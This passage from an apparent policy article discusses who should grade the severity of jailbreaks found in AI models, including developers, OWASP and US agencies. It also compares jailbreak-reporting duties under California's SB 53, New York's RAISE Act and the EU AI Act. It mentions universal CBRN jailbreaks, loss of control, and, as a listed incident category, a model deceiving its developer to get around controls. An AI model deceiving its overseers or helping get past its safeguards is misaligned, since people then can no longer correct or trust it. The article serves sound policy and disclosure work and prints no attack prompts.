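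Developers are well placed to grade severity because they know how their safeguards work, can start at once, and can search their usage records for signs of abuse, as Anthropic did after Pliny's claim. But they have a reason to grade low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They add that many of the rubrics are secret and inconsistent, and that a finding one company treats as top severity might barely interest another.

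The CJS rule against lowering a score helps only after someone has calculated the score. A developer that wants a low level can give low marks on the individual axes, and capability gain is the most tempting one because a 0 there ends the process. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding would probably have scored 0 on capability gain and been rated CJS-0. That rating may well be correct, but Anthropic would have been judging its own product, and an official who already distrusted the company would have had little reason to accept the rating.

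Proposals for outside grading differ mainly in whom they rely on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and want an independent expert to hear appeals. Resilient Cyber would give control of the severity scale to an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards and is developing its own AI scoring system. The author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias, but the argument is fair, since software vendors would also face doubts if they controlled the standard for rating their own bugs.

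CNAS would have the US government judge severity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other developers' models, rate it and authorise public disclosure. CNAS proposes its own four axes for the rating. One of them, which the CJS scale lacks, is whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a conversation or a long task by an AI agent.

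Government testers could judge capability gain more credibly than a developer could. Letting the government authorise disclosure is more troubling, because it could replace a company's veto with an official one. Moussouris's warning that governments want vulnerabilities for their own attacks applies directly to the National Security Agency, which also conducts offensive operations. The government was also a party to the dispute in June.

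The developer should probably grade severity first, because speed matters, and an outside expert should repeat the capability test if the tester or another affected company objects. The NDA would then have to let the tester show the expert the finding and the developer's reply. OpenAI's public bounty terms, which make "communications" confidential, list no such exception.

### What developers must report by law

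California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
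- harm from a catastrophic risk coming to pass, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's expert help
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, much less than California allows.

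The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice sets deadlines for the initial report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for several other kinds of harm.

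| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would a tester's jailbreak count if nobody had misused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The state | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Not as a serious incident |
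| Anthropic's voluntary promise | "Appropriate government counterparts" | "Quickly" | Yes, if Anthropic considers it significant |

These laws mostly cover harm that has already occurred, and a jailbreak is only a means of causing harm. California's fourth category does not require an injury, but it covers a model that deceives its developer, not a person who gets past the safeguards. So Amazon's finding, which led to the first export controls on an AI model, would probably not have been reportable under any of the three laws. Nor, probably, would a universal CBRN jailbreak that a bounty participant reports and nobody misuses.

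European law may require developers to report such a jailbreak in another way. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must update the safety report they give the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. A universal jailbreak of the filters against bioweapons could well undermine that case.

The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also came closer to covering jailbreaks. It counted a critical failure of a model's technical controls if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments made the act more like California's.

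Exempting most jailbreaks from required reporting seems reasonable, because testers find them constantly, many are trivial, and an emergency office that received every one would soon stop reading them. But waiting for harm before requiring a report defeats the purpose when the harm could be a mass-casualty attack. Governments could instead require a confidential report, without the prompt, of any universal CBRN jailbreak and of any cyber jailbreak above a set severity level.

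When Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would return, it promised something similar for "significant" jailbreaks, along with round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels. It did not define "significant" or give a number of days. A law would have to do both, and a legal threshold would make self-grading riskier, because a developer could avoid the duty to report by rating a jailbreak one level lower. Testers should therefore be free to send the same agency their own account of the finding and its severity, even if their NDA bars them from making it public.
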